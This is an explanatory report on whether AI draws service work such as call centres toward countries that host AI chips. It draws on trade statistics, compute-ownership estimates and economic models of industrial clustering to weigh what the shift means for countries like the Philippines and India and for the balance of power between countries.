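# Whether AI draws service work toward countries that host computing power, and what that does to the balance of power between countries

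## What it would mean for AI to pull service work toward computing power

An artificial intelligence (AI) program that answers a customer in Jakarta or drafts a contract for a firm in Lagos gets its computing power from specialised chips in a particular building, which relies on a nearby power grid and is subject to the government of the country where it stands. A few countries host most of those chips, the United States above all, and a few firms own most of them. Service work that people do at a desk or on a phone, such as customer support, software, accounting and design, could therefore drift toward the countries that host the chips. If it does, countries that have built export industries on such work, including India and the Philippines, could lose income, and the host countries may gain both money and influence.

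Suppose a bank in Sydney pays a contractor in Manila to answer its customers' calls and messages, then ends the contract and buys an AI service that runs on chips in Virginia. Contracts like this are already under pressure. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reported that automation had started to replace tasks that outsourcing workers in the two countries once handled.

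Jobs have mostly disappeared from Manila without reappearing in Virginia, because a data centre needs very few staff for the amount of work its machines do. The Philippines no longer exports the support service to Australia, and which country now does depends on who signs the contract and who sends the invoice. Profit goes to the owners of the AI supplier, who may live far from Virginia. The old contractor's profit may not have stayed in Manila either, since foreign groups own many of the large outsourcing firms there. The Philippine government loses the tax on the workers' wages, while the supplier owes tax on its profit wherever it books that profit. The United States has gained at least a little control, because an American court or agency can order the company that runs the data centre to hand over data or stop serving a customer. It could not do this to a call centre in Manila unless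 an American group owned it.

### Compute, the cloud and trade in services

Computing power for AI is usually called compute. Analysts measure it by the number of specialised chips or by the calculations those chips can perform, and a compute-rich country has a large share of the world's AI chips on its territory. AI uses compute for training, which builds a model once and at great cost, and for inference, which runs the finished model each time someone uses it. Every question the bank's customers type triggers inference, whereas the training happened earlier and possibly in another country. The difference matters for geography because a customer with a blocked card is waiting for the answer, while no customer is waiting as a model trains.

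A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power and cooling they need. The cloud is a way of selling what those servers do. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a consultation draft for the statisticians who compile trade and national accounts, defines it as computing, storage and related services that customers use over a network, on demand and in metered amounts. Providers sell it at several levels, from bare computing capacity on which customers install their own software, to finished applications, to whole business processes such as payroll. The Sydney bank is buying at one of the higher levels. Its supplier may rent the chips from one of the hyperscalers, the few firms that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the bank might never see that layer.

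The *Handbook on Measuring Digital Trade*, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) wrote with the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, gives the standard definition of digitally delivered services. It covers every international transaction in which the supplier delivers the service remotely over a computer network, including by phone, video call or email, but excludes the work of a consultant who flies out to the client. By this definition, the bank imported a digitally delivered service when it used the Manila team and still imports one now that it uses AI. The WTO's *Digitally Delivered Services Trade Dataset* lists both remote professional advice and cloud computing as examples of the category. The change can therefore be completely invisible in a world total, so one has to look at the figures country by country.

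The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook* (2026) puts world exports of digitally delivered services at $5.26 trillion in 2025, up 10% on the year and equal to 15.2% of all exports of goods and services. Support desks are a small part of this total, which also covers finance, software and many kinds of professional services. The United States exported $815 billion, or 15.5% of the total, followed by the United Kingdom and then Ireland with $463 billion. India came fourth with $328 billion (6.2%), and its exports grew by 18%, the fastest growth among the thirty largest exporters. China's share was 4.7%. The Philippines exported $24 billion, or about 0.5%.

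UNCTAD's *Digital economy and technology* (2026) is the best source for the split between richer and poorer countries. Developed economies accounted for almost $4.2 trillion in 2025 and developing economies for an estimated $1.3 trillion, or roughly a quarter. The two figures add up to slightly more than the WTO's total because UNCTAD counts all services that suppliers *could* deliver over a network, whether or not they did. UNCTAD's *International trade* (2026) therefore treats that value as an upper limit on digitally delivered trade.

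The developing countries' quarter is very unevenly distributed. According to UNCTAD, five economies account for more than half of the group's total services exports. The group includes Singapore, which by the WTO's count exported nearly ten times as much in digitally delivered services as the Philippines did. Digitally delivered services make up only about 15% of the least developed countries' services exports, compared with 56% worldwide. A shift of this work toward compute-rich countries would therefore directly hurt fairly few exporters. Most of the poorest countries would instead lose a route to growth that they had hoped to take and have barely started on.

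### Four places that need not coincide

Arguments about who gains from AI often fail to distinguish four places: where the chips are, where their owner has its headquarters, where the service income is recorded, and where people work. In the simplest version of the bank's story, the first three are all in the United States, because an American hyperscaler owns the chips in Virginia and sends the invoice from the United States. But all four can be in different countries. A Canadian company could serve Australian customers using its own chips in Virginia, invoice them through a subsidiary in Luxembourg, and keep employing thirty people in Manila to take the calls that the AI cannot finish.

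The Luxembourg part resembles actual practice. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts notes that several billing centres there handle invoices for cloud services, although the companies have neither their headquarters nor cloud-related intellectual property in the country.

The draft guidance also contains a worked example of what such arrangements do to the accounts. Customers in one country pay 100 to a provider's headquarters in a second country. The servers stand in a third, and headquarters passes 60 to its subsidiary there to cover the running costs of the data centre, keeping 40. Fitted to the bank, with Luxembourg left out for simplicity, the entries look like this:

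| Country | If statisticians follow the chips | If statisticians follow the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Australia (customer) | Imports 100 from the United States | Imports 100 from Canada |
| United States (chips) | Exports 100 to Australia; pays 40 in dividends to Canada | Exports 60 to Canada |
| Canada (headquarters) | Receives 40 in dividends | Exports 100 to Australia; imports 60 from the United States |

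Either way, the United States ends up with 60 and Canada with 40. Gross domestic product differs because it counts production inside a country and leaves out dividends from abroad. The disputed 40 adds to American GDP in the first column and to Canadian GDP in the second.

The working group regards the first column as the ideal and the second as the practical choice, because the physical place of processing often changes and even the providers cannot easily determine it. Trade statistics will therefore mostly show where the money goes, which makes them an imperfect guide to whether service exports are following the chips. For example, a service could run entirely in Virginia and add little to recorded American exports, while a small country with an invoicing office could appear to be a major exporter of AI services.

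If the supplier instead served the bank from chips in Sydney, through an Australian subsidiary, one Australian resident would be paying another, and statisticians would record no import of services. The only cross-border flow in the accounts would be the dividends the subsidiary sent to its parent. The chips and the recorded output would be in Australia, but the owner and much of the profit would still be abroad.

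### Five links in the argument

The claim that AI pulls service work toward compute-rich countries, and power along with it, is really five claims joined end to end:

1. Compute clusters in a few countries.
2. AI takes over or reshapes service tasks.
3. The output of those tasks moves to where the compute is.
4. The income moves with the output.
5. The countries that host compute gain leverage over the rest.

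Each can fail while the others hold.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a small number of companies in a few economies that control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres. But work can follow chips to a few countries only if the chips stay located there, whoever controls them. Training could remain at a handful of very large sites while inference, which is what a customer such as a bank buys, spreads toward the customers. Law may also encourage this spread. The working group gives the example of Brazil's data protection act, under which a cloud provider may have to keep data centres in Brazil or else guarantee compliance through contracts and technical measures.

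Whether AI takes over service tasks, and whose, is a separate question. The World Bank (2026), announcing its report, estimated that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, against 14.2% in high-income countries. It expects AI to raise productivity meaningfully in a further 16.2% of jobs in developing economies. But these averages cover whole workforces, including farmers and market traders, so they are a poor guide to the risk facing a call centre in Manila. The evidence there is mixed so far. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) cites an industry association's figure that employment in Philippine contact centres and related outsourcing rose to 1.68 million. The association has an interest in reporting good news, and headcount can rise while the work itself changes, but if AI were simply replacing these workers, one would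 not expect their number to rise.

Even if AI does most of the work, a country may keep its service exports, because much depends on who sells the finished service. If the bank keeps its Manila contractor, and the contractor uses a model in Virginia to handle nine calls in ten, the Philippines still exports the whole support service and sends abroad only the fee for the computing it now imports. Something similar may already be common in Europe. The WTO estimates that the European Union exported over $525 billion of AI-enabled services in 2024, up from $230 billion in 2022, in the sectors where it could match the data. These are European exports wherever the models ran. The estimate builds on surveys of which firms use AI, so it doesn't measure how much of the work AI did. Ordinary trade statistics don't measure this either, since they record what firms sell, not how they produce it.

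One country's service exports can also fall sharply without an equal rise elsewhere, because AI can be cheaper than the work it replaces. If the AI service costs the bank a fifth of the old contract, the Philippines loses five times as much in exports as the new supplier's country gains. The difference stays in Australia as a saving for the bank or its customers.

A country's income can also differ from its output. In the working group's example, the country with the servers keeps 60, which has to cover the subsidiary's costs of running the data centre, and the remaining 40 goes to headquarters. A country could therefore host a great deal of AI production and receive little of the profit. A country with few chips on its soil could also do well by owning chips elsewhere.

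Unlike the other claims, the claim about leverage concerns what a government *could* do. The World Bank sees a risk that the concentration of AI production will create dependency, though it adds that the same concentration allows countries to customise existing models without spending billions on building their own. A host country has strong leverage only if its customers cannot easily go elsewhere. The Sydney bank might switch suppliers, hire again in Manila, or run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. It is also unclear which government holds the leverage. If a Canadian company operates chips in Virginia, the Canadian and US governments both have some legal authority over the operation.

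A country that hosts computing power can have leverage over another even if no jobs or exports have moved. If a Manila contractor keeps all its workers and clients but passes every call through a model in Virginia, the Philippines loses no exports. The contractor would still be in serious trouble if someone in the United States switched the service off.

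## Where AI computing power is and who controls it

Besides the American authorities, the Manila contractor depends on the company that runs the chips in Virginia and, less directly, on the firms that design and make new ones. How many countries are in the same position depends on where the world's AI chips are. Nobody has an exact count, because companies seldom disclose how many chips they have or where they keep them. Researchers make estimates from customs records, company accounts and public announcements. All the estimates put the United States far ahead, but they differ on the size of its lead and, most of all, on China's share.

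### Following the chips through customs

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, publishes the newest estimate by country in its running summary, *Geopolitics of AI*. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% in all other countries combined. The group published these figures on 27 October 2026 and last updated the database behind them on 12 November.

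The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that almost every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. The method therefore starts there and uses customs records to trace where the chips go next. Chips that China makes for itself may not appear in those records, so Epoch AI adds data on domestic production.

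The 72% covers more than four years of deliveries, and the American share rose over that time. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, 何 reports. Six months of deliveries can shift the overall share because the total grows so fast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At such rates, roughly two-fifths of all the compute in place by mid-2026 had arrived in the previous six months, which implies that the American share of earlier deliveries was about 68%. Chips from before 2022 are too few to matter, so 72% is also a fair approximation of the American share of today's stock.

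何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, compared with its 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere. One reason is that American export controls keep out the strongest chips. To compare different chips, Epoch AI usually converts them into "H100-equivalents", named after a common chip from the American designer Nvidia, using the highest number of simple (8-bit) operations each chip can perform per second. The conversion is rough, since two chips with the same rating can perform quite differently on real work.

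Customs records also depend on honest declarations. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Going by the Malaysian figures alone, most of those servers would appear to have stayed in Malaysia. Juniewicz argues in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that the gap fits a pattern of smuggling. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

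### Counting by owner

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, mostly in chips of its own design. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. Epoch AI starts from estimated sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips, then divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and data on the largest sites (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

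The five companies' 71% share and the United States' 72% share are close by coincidence. Any chips that Microsoft runs in Sydney would count towards the companies' share but not the American territorial share. The reverse is true of the chips that Elon Musk's xAI runs in Memphis. American companies as a whole must own more than 71%, because xAI and other American firms outside the five also own chips.

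Smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out, could explain most of the gap between China's 5% share by owner and its 10% share by territory. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world's stock, the whole stock was about 20 million, and the median smuggling estimate would add roughly 3 percentage points to China's share, bringing it above 8%. Differences in dates and in the chips covered could account for the rest. The range of smuggling estimates is wide, so the exact sum is unreliable.

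Neither measure shows when a Chinese company rents compute abroad. If it rents an American firm's servers in Malaysia, the chips count as Malaysian by territory and American by owner, though the user is Chinese. The same problem arises inside the United States. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) cautions that it tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic relies mostly on Google and Amazon. In Epoch AI's entry for a planned expansion of a site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle leases the cluster, Microsoft leases it from Oracle, and OpenAI rents it from Microsoft. The Sydney bank's AI supplier could come after OpenAI in this chain, and trouble at any company in it could interrupt the bank's service.

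### Known sites and planned sites

Older figures from Epoch AI, which still circulate, put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. A cluster is a group of AI chips joined by a fast network so they can work on one task. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the research behind these figures, cautions that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, since access to many clusters is sold over the cloud.

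These figures come from an incomplete list of known clusters. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who worked with the same data, treat the Chinese entries as lower bounds because so little about Chinese computing is public. China's true share in 2025 could have been above or below 15%, because the count for other countries was incomplete too. For the same reason, the later drop to 10% is poor evidence that China's share fell by a third. The ownership data are better evidence of some decline, because they show the Chinese share shrinking over time under one consistent method.

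Lists of very large sites are narrower still. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI's list of July 2026 had more than 60 such sites in operation or under construction, with the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or about 27% of the compute then deployed worldwide. Three of the top 60 were in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Such lists can understate the share of a country that spreads its chips over many medium-sized buildings, so they are a worse guide to national shares than the customs data.

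Planned sites can distort the picture much more. The cluster list includes the second phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi, due in 2030, with roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. The Epoch AI researchers rate the project as likely, but they call its computing figure a very rough estimate based on the announced power supply and completion year. They also list a rumoured Meta campus of the same size, which they rate as unlikely. Counting such projects with the chips already running could make the United Arab Emirates look like a leading compute power years before it is one.

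In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) separate existing from planned capacity and measure both in electrical power, which is easier to find in planning documents than chip numbers. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres and identified those built for AI from direct evidence where they had it, and otherwise from signs such as liquid cooling and dense racks. They classed sites with no public evidence either way as unknown, so they may have missed AI sites in countries that publish little. The United States had 67% of the identified AI capacity in 2024. If documented plans go ahead, it will have 73% in 2030, and Texas alone will host nearly as much as all countries outside the United States combined.

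| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Compute added since 2022, by country | 72% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Compute at the end of 2025, by owner | 71% for five companies alone | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, clusters | Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Xie and colleagues | Power capacity of identified AI sites, 2030, with plans | 73% | 5% |

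The customs estimate is the most useful of these for judging whether service work follows compute, because it covers the largest part of the world's chips and sorts them by territory. The ownership estimate is more useful for questions of profit and control. The projection for 2030 is the weakest evidence, though it suggests that companies' announced plans will not spread compute much more evenly.

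### Countries with some compute and countries with none

Shares of a world total give little information about the many countries that divide the remaining 18%. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins of the University of Oxford took a census of cloud regions, the named locations where a cloud provider runs data centres and sells their services. They checked which AI chips the large providers offered in each region.

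The census divides the world into three groups. Countries in the "Compute North" host cloud regions with chips powerful enough for training advanced models. Those in the "Compute South" host chips better suited to inference. The remaining countries are "compute deserts", with no AI chips in the public cloud. The grouping depends on chip type, so a country can move from South to North when a provider installs newer chips.

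A Compute South country lacks the hardware to train an advanced model but could still host AI services. It may be good enough for the Sydney bank, since many models can answer customers on modest chips. Firms in a compute desert cannot run AI services on a public cloud at home, so they have to send every request abroad or buy their own machines.

The census records which types of chip are on sale in a region, but not how many there are, so a country with a few hundred advanced chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use, as Meta largely does, and those in government supercomputers. Countries in the North are much less equal than the label suggests, since customs data show that one of them has 72% of the world's compute.

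In a later paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu considered not only where computing power is located but also which countries the cloud provider and the chip designer come from. A country can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, a government that persuades Amazon to open a cloud region gains AI computing power on its territory, but the provider is still American, and American companies designed nearly all the chips.

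### Who runs data centres outside the United States

If American firms also run much of the compute abroad, the territorial figures understate American influence. To test this in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Aris Richardson, Haley Yi and colleagues (2025) used public information to build a dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. Where they could, they recorded the year each project was announced, its investment value and the nationality of the company operating the data centre.

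American companies operate 18% of the projects, but those projects make up 48% of total investment value, which the researchers use as a stand-in for computing capacity. The average American-run project is therefore worth about four times as much as the average of the rest. Measured by investment, about half of foreign compute appears to depend on American firms, much more than a count of projects would suggest.

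The 48% figure is an early estimate, and projects with no identified operator make up 36% of the value. If some of those operators are American, the true American share is higher and could be well over half. Investment value is also an imperfect proxy for computing power. A billion dollars buys different amounts of it depending on how much goes on land, buildings and power, and a company may never spend all the money it announces. Public information is more likely to cover large and well-publicised projects, which American firms may be especially likely to run. The sample also includes projects at the planning stage, so it reflects both the present and the near future.

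### Territory, operator and chip supplier

Control over AI compute has three layers, and a different government may have influence over each. The government of the country where a data centre is located can tax it, regulate it, seize it or cut its power. The operator's home government can order the company to refuse a customer. The chip supplier's government can restrict sales of new chips, but it has less control over chips already installed.

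Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which countries hold a position in each, either through activity on their territory or through companies based there. The two can differ widely. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one of the activities takes place in the country. Vietnam has four positions on its territory, while its own firms hold one. They argue that neither kind of link is enough by itself to give a government control, because a foreign firm may be able to leave its host country, and a home government may lack the legal power to direct what its firm does elsewhere.

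The United States has the strongest position on all three layers. Most of the chips are on its territory, its companies own most of the world's compute and run much of the compute in other countries, and four of the five main chip designers that Epoch AI tracks (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) are American. China is the only other country with a substantial presence on every layer, though a much smaller one. Huawei has become the largest source of new AI compute for Chinese companies, but Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

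Taiwan matters almost entirely as a supplier of chips. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes the advanced processors and does the advanced packaging that Epoch AI tracks for the leading designers. The American position in chips therefore depends on factories outside the United States. Taiwan's government could in principle interrupt supply to everyone, including the American hyperscalers, though this would badly damage its own economy.

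Several countries are trying to host more AI data centres on their territory, and some also want to operate them. The Indian conglomerate Reliance is planning its own very large data centre in Gujarat. If it goes ahead, India will control both the territory and the operator, but the chips will come from Nvidia. Humain in Saudi Arabia has a similar plan and also intends to buy from Nvidia. In Abu Dhabi, the local company G42 is building a huge campus that American companies will help to operate, so the Emirates will clearly control only the territory.

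Dependence on suppliers is a greater worry because chips don't last for decades and the world's stock is growing. By Emberson's estimate, the stock doubles about every seven months, so a country that received no new chips would see its share of world compute halve in that time, even if it lost no machines. Even if the Philippines built its own data centre and a Philippine company ran it, the Manila contractor would still rely on American designers and Taiwanese factories for the next generation of chips.

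## Why industries cluster, and when cheaper trade makes them cluster more

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but call centres, software firms and design studios may or may not move there too. Firms and workers often gather in one place because being near one another raises what they earn. Economists call this agglomeration and have studied it for more than a century. Some of its causes act on people and others on plants and machines, a difference that matters for AI because a data centre holds many machines and very few people.

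### Workers, suppliers and ideas

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall gave the classic explanation of why a trade often stayed in one district for generations. Trades usually started where natural conditions favored them. Sheffield made cutlery because the local grit was excellent for grindstones, and Staffordshire made pottery because it had cheap coal, although the materials for the pots came from far away.

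Marshall argued that a trade stays where it is because the people in it benefit from being near one another. Employers go where they can find workers with the right skill, and those workers go where many employers want it, so neither side depends on a single partner. Suppliers also set up nearby. A specialised machine may be too expensive for one small workshop, but a supplier serving fifty workshops can keep it running all day. The secrets of the trade also become common knowledge, "as it were in the air", and when one person has a new idea, others take it up and improve it.

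Marshall also described forces that spread industry out. Shops and offices bid up rents in the middle of large towns, so factories move to the outskirts. Cheaper freight concentrates production because each place buys more from a distance, but cheaper travel lets skilled people set up near their customers, as English mechanics did when they took their machinery abroad. He thought the railway, the printing press and the telegraph were already helping isolated factories. An Australian bank that manages a support team in Manila by phone and video depends on similar improvements in communication.

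Duranton and Puga (2003), in *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies*, sort the causes by how a cluster helps firms, through sharing, matching and learning, rather than by what firms get from it, as Marshall does. Matching, for example, could apply to workers, suppliers or even ideas, because a firm has a better chance of finding one that suits it when there are more of them in one place.

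Duranton and Puga's simplest case of sharing is an ice rink. A thousand people can share one, but nobody can build a thousandth of a rink for private use. Users have to travel to the rink, so they live nearby, and as their number grows, the area gets crowded or the last arrivals live too far away. A city built around one such facility would stop growing when crowding cancelled the saving from sharing it. Duranton and Puga doubt that single large facilities explain many real cities, and they note that factory towns are the exception in most countries.

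They put more weight on many small fixed costs that add up. Each maker of a specialised input must cover a fixed cost, so a larger industry can support more such makers, and the wider choice of inputs makes the firms that buy them more productive. In their model, an industry's output equals its labour force raised to the power 1 + e, where e is positive and measures the gain from variety. If e is 0.1, doubling the labour force multiplies output by 2.14, even though no buyer of inputs has economies of scale of its own.

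Like the ice rink, a data centre is a huge, expensive facility that many people share. But a customer in Sydney or Lagos can use chips in Virginia without going there, so the most obvious reason for people to gather around such a facility is missing.

*The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies* (Puga, 2009) reports substantial evidence that firms and workers are more productive in large, dense places. Puga finds the existing models of sharing and matching good, but thinks economists understand learning in cities much less well. This gap weakens any prediction about AI, because people often explain clusters of technology firms by what their staff learn from each other.

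### How a small lead can become a large one

Knowledge may not be necessary for clustering. Krugman's *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography* (1991) showed that economies of scale and transport costs can be enough. His model has two regions with equal farmland. Farmers cannot move, but factory workers can. Each manufactured product has a fixed cost, so making it at a single site is cheaper, and the best site is near the larger group of buyers because that saves on transport.

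When factories open in one region, workers move there and spend their wages locally, which enlarges the market and attracts more factories. Living there also becomes cheaper, because more goods are made nearby and carry no transport costs. Competition, however, encourages factories to spread out, because a factory that moves to the emptier region has few rivals for the farmers' business there, as long as transport is expensive enough to keep distant factories out.

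Krugman illustrates this with an economy that spends 30% of its income on manufactures, and in which a firm that raises its price by 1% sells about 4% less. He models transport costs as a share of each shipment lost on the way. If half is lost, manufacturing spreads evenly. If only a quarter is lost, it all ends up in one region. Suppose all the factories are already in one region and a single firm leaves for the other, where it has to pay higher wages because its workers must import almost everything they buy. By his formula, the firm would sell about 25% more than it needs to make the move worthwhile if half of each shipment is lost, and about 22% less than it needs if a quarter is lost.

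Which region an industry clusters in can depend on a slight head start when transport becomes cheap enough. But this process depends on people who move and spend their wages where they work. A server moved to Texas doesn't add to local demand for housing and food as a worker would.

### A model in which only capital moves

The footloose capital model, introduced by Rogers and Martin (1995) in *Industrial location and public infrastructure*, is a better starting point for data centres. Baldwin and Martin, in *Agglomeration and regional growth*, describe a version with two countries, North and South. Each firm needs one unit of capital, such as a machine or a patent, which its owner can put to work in either country. Workers and capital owners do not move, and the owners receive their profits at home.

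Three quantities describe the outcome:

- s is the North's share of all spending in the two countries.
- n is the North's share of firms.
- f is the freeness of trade, which runs from 0 (no trade) to 1 (trade without any cost). It measures how much an exporter sells in a market compared with an otherwise identical local firm. At f = 0.5, the exporter sells half as much.

Suppose there are 100 firms, total spending is 100, the North has 60 of that spending, and f is 0.5. If firms are divided in proportion to spending, 60 are in the North and 40 in the South. In the northern market, the 40 southern exporters compete at half strength, so they count as 20 local firms. That market therefore has the equivalent of 80 local firms, and each northern firm sells 60/80 = 0.75 there. The southern market has 40 local firms plus the equivalent of 30 more, so a southern firm sells 40/70 = 0.57 there and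 a northern exporter sells half of that. In total, a northern firm sells about 1.04 and a southern firm about 0.95.

Since the northern firms earn more, capital moves north until the difference disappears. That happens when the North has 80 firms. Northern spending of 60 then faces the equivalent of 90 firms, southern spending of 40 faces the equivalent of 60, and every firm sells exactly 1. The general formula is:

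n = 1/2 + [(1 + f) / (1 − f)] × (s − 1/2)

The fraction in square brackets is greater than 1 whenever there is any trade, so the larger market attracts a more than proportional share of firms, which economists call the home-market effect. The effect strengthens as trade becomes freer, because firms in the larger market can still reach buyers in the smaller one. When the formula gives more than 100%, all the firms are in the North.

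The table shows the result when the North has 60% of spending. The middle column converts f into an ordinary trade cost, again assuming that a firm loses about 4% of its sales when it raises its price by 1%.

| Freeness of trade (f) | Extra cost of selling abroad | North's share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No trade possible | 60% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 80% |
| 2/3 and above, short of 1 | 14% or less | 100% |

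A better connection to the outside world can therefore reduce the smaller country's share of firms. If a new port or cable raises f from 0.2 to 0.5, that share drops from 35% to 20%. Rogers and Martin find the same effect in their model of regional policy, where paying for a poor country's international links makes firms leave, while paying for its domestic infrastructure draws them in. Whether real cables have had this effect is an empirical question, and the model omits much of what a cable does, such as letting a Manila contractor find foreign clients.

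The home-market effect has limits. Head and his co-authors examined three other models with economies of scale and trade costs. The effect held in two, but it can reverse in the third, which ties each variety of a product to a nation rather than a firm. Advice on Philippine tax law is perhaps closer to that case. Ottaviano (2001), in *Footloose Capital, Market Access, and the Geography of Regional State Aid*, adds that with more than two countries, location depends on a firm's access to all markets together, so a small central country may attract more firms than a large remote one. He also notes that trade costs in other industries can cancel the effect.

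### When distance costs almost nothing

At f = 1, the formula breaks down because it divides by zero. Baldwin (2005) explains why in *Industry location*. If trade is free, every firm sells the same amount wherever it is located, so any division of firms between the countries is as good as any other. Sending the text of a customer's question to another continent costs very little, so f is close to 1 for the output of AI chips.

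When trade is almost free (f near 1), large markets attract firms only weakly, and even a slight difference in costs can outweigh their pull. The model normally assumes that costs are the same everywhere, but suppose they differ. If all the firms are in the North, which has 60% of spending, and f is 0.95, a firm would gain by moving South if its costs there were just 0.3% lower. The required saving is never more than about 0.7%, whatever the value of f. The large market has more pull when spending is more concentrated. If the North has 90% of spending, the required saving can reach 16%, but at f = 0.95 it is only 1.3%.

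So the size of the American market does little to explain where a company puts chips that serve the whole world. Ordinary differences in electricity prices could easily matter more. But f is not close to 1 for every AI service. It is lower if a law requires a bank to keep its data in its home country, or if users notice the latency, the delay between sending a request and receiving the reply, which grows with distance.

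### Where the profits go

In this model, people in one country can own firms located in the other. Suppose a third of all spending comes from profits and the rest from wages, which are split equally between the two countries. If people in the North own 80% of the capital, they do 60% of the spending, as in the table.

At f = 0.2, the North hosts 65 of the 100 firms but owns 80, so the profits of 15 firms in the South go north. At f = 0.5, the North hosts as many firms as it owns. Once f reaches 2/3, all the firms are in the North, but people in the South own 20 of them, so those profits go south. Baldwin and Martin explain the reversal by two opposing forces. When trade is expensive, capital from the richer country goes abroad to escape crowded competition at home, but cheap trade makes access to the richer market more valuable.

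Because owners spend their profits at home, a firm that moves doesn't enlarge the market it moves into. The model has a home-market effect, but clustering doesn't reinforce itself as it does in Krugman's model. Baldwin and Martin find that the model's equilibrium is always stable, so a small disturbance doesn't cause all industry to move to one country.

The result is very different when capital cannot move, for example when it consists of the skills of people who stay in their country. New capital then creates income and spending where it arises, which makes further investment there more profitable. In the example above, once f passes 0.5, this feedback leads people in the North to keep investing and people in the South to stop. In AI, chips are more like mobile capital, and the know-how of the people who build models is more like immobile capital.

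Both versions understate how much workers can lose. In them, when all the firms leave the South, its workers move to a traditional sector at the same wage, and lose only because they now pay trade costs on everything the firms make. A call-centre worker in Manila whose job moved abroad would probably do worse.

### Core, periphery and the way back

Wages do respond in Krugman and Venables's model (*Globalization and the Inequality of Nations*, 1995). It suits comparisons between nations better than Krugman's earlier model because it assumes that workers cannot move between countries. Firms attract one another because manufacturers buy parts from other manufacturers, so a country with many manufacturers is a good place to sell parts and a cheap place to buy them.

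Krugman and Venables model two identical countries as transport costs fall. While transport is expensive, each country makes most of what it needs. Below a critical cost, a small lead in manufacturing in one country keeps growing, because suppliers and their customers locate near each other. That country becomes an industrial core and the other a periphery with little industry. Demand for labour rises in the core and falls in the periphery, and if manufacturing is a large enough part of the economy, real wages in the two countries diverge.

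If transport costs keep falling, industry eventually spreads out again because of the wage gap that clustering created. Being close to suppliers and customers saves firms less and less, while the periphery's low wages save them as much as before, so at some point firms do better by moving there. Wages then converge. The periphery gains in this phase, and the core may lose.

Krugman and Venables present the story as suggestive and think changing technology has probably mattered more than transport. Still, the growth of call centres in India and the Philippines looks much like their second phase, because telephone and internet links became good enough for companies to hire low-wage workers far away and stay in touch with them.

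AI could interrupt this second phase, which depends on firms needing many workers. If software does most of the work, low wages save a firm very little. Trade costs could then fall to zero without bringing any industry back to low-wage countries, and a country like the Philippines would lose its main attraction for firms.

### The forces in each part of the AI industry

The same force can be strong in one part of the AI industry and almost absent in another. The table gives a rough judgement for each part, inferred from how the work is done.

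| Force | Data centres | AI developers | Firms that build on AI | Service workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of skilled workers | Weak once built | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Shared suppliers and facilities | Strong for power and networks | Weak for chips, which they can rent remotely | Weak for compute, stronger for other services | Moderate |
| Learning from neighbours | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
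| Closeness to customers | Matters for fast replies or local data rules | Weak | Often strong | Depends on language and hours |
| Wages | Weak | Weak against the value of top staff | Moderate | Strong, toward low-wage countries |
| Rents and congestion | Strong, toward places with spare land and power | Felt, but often outweighed | Moderate | Moderate |

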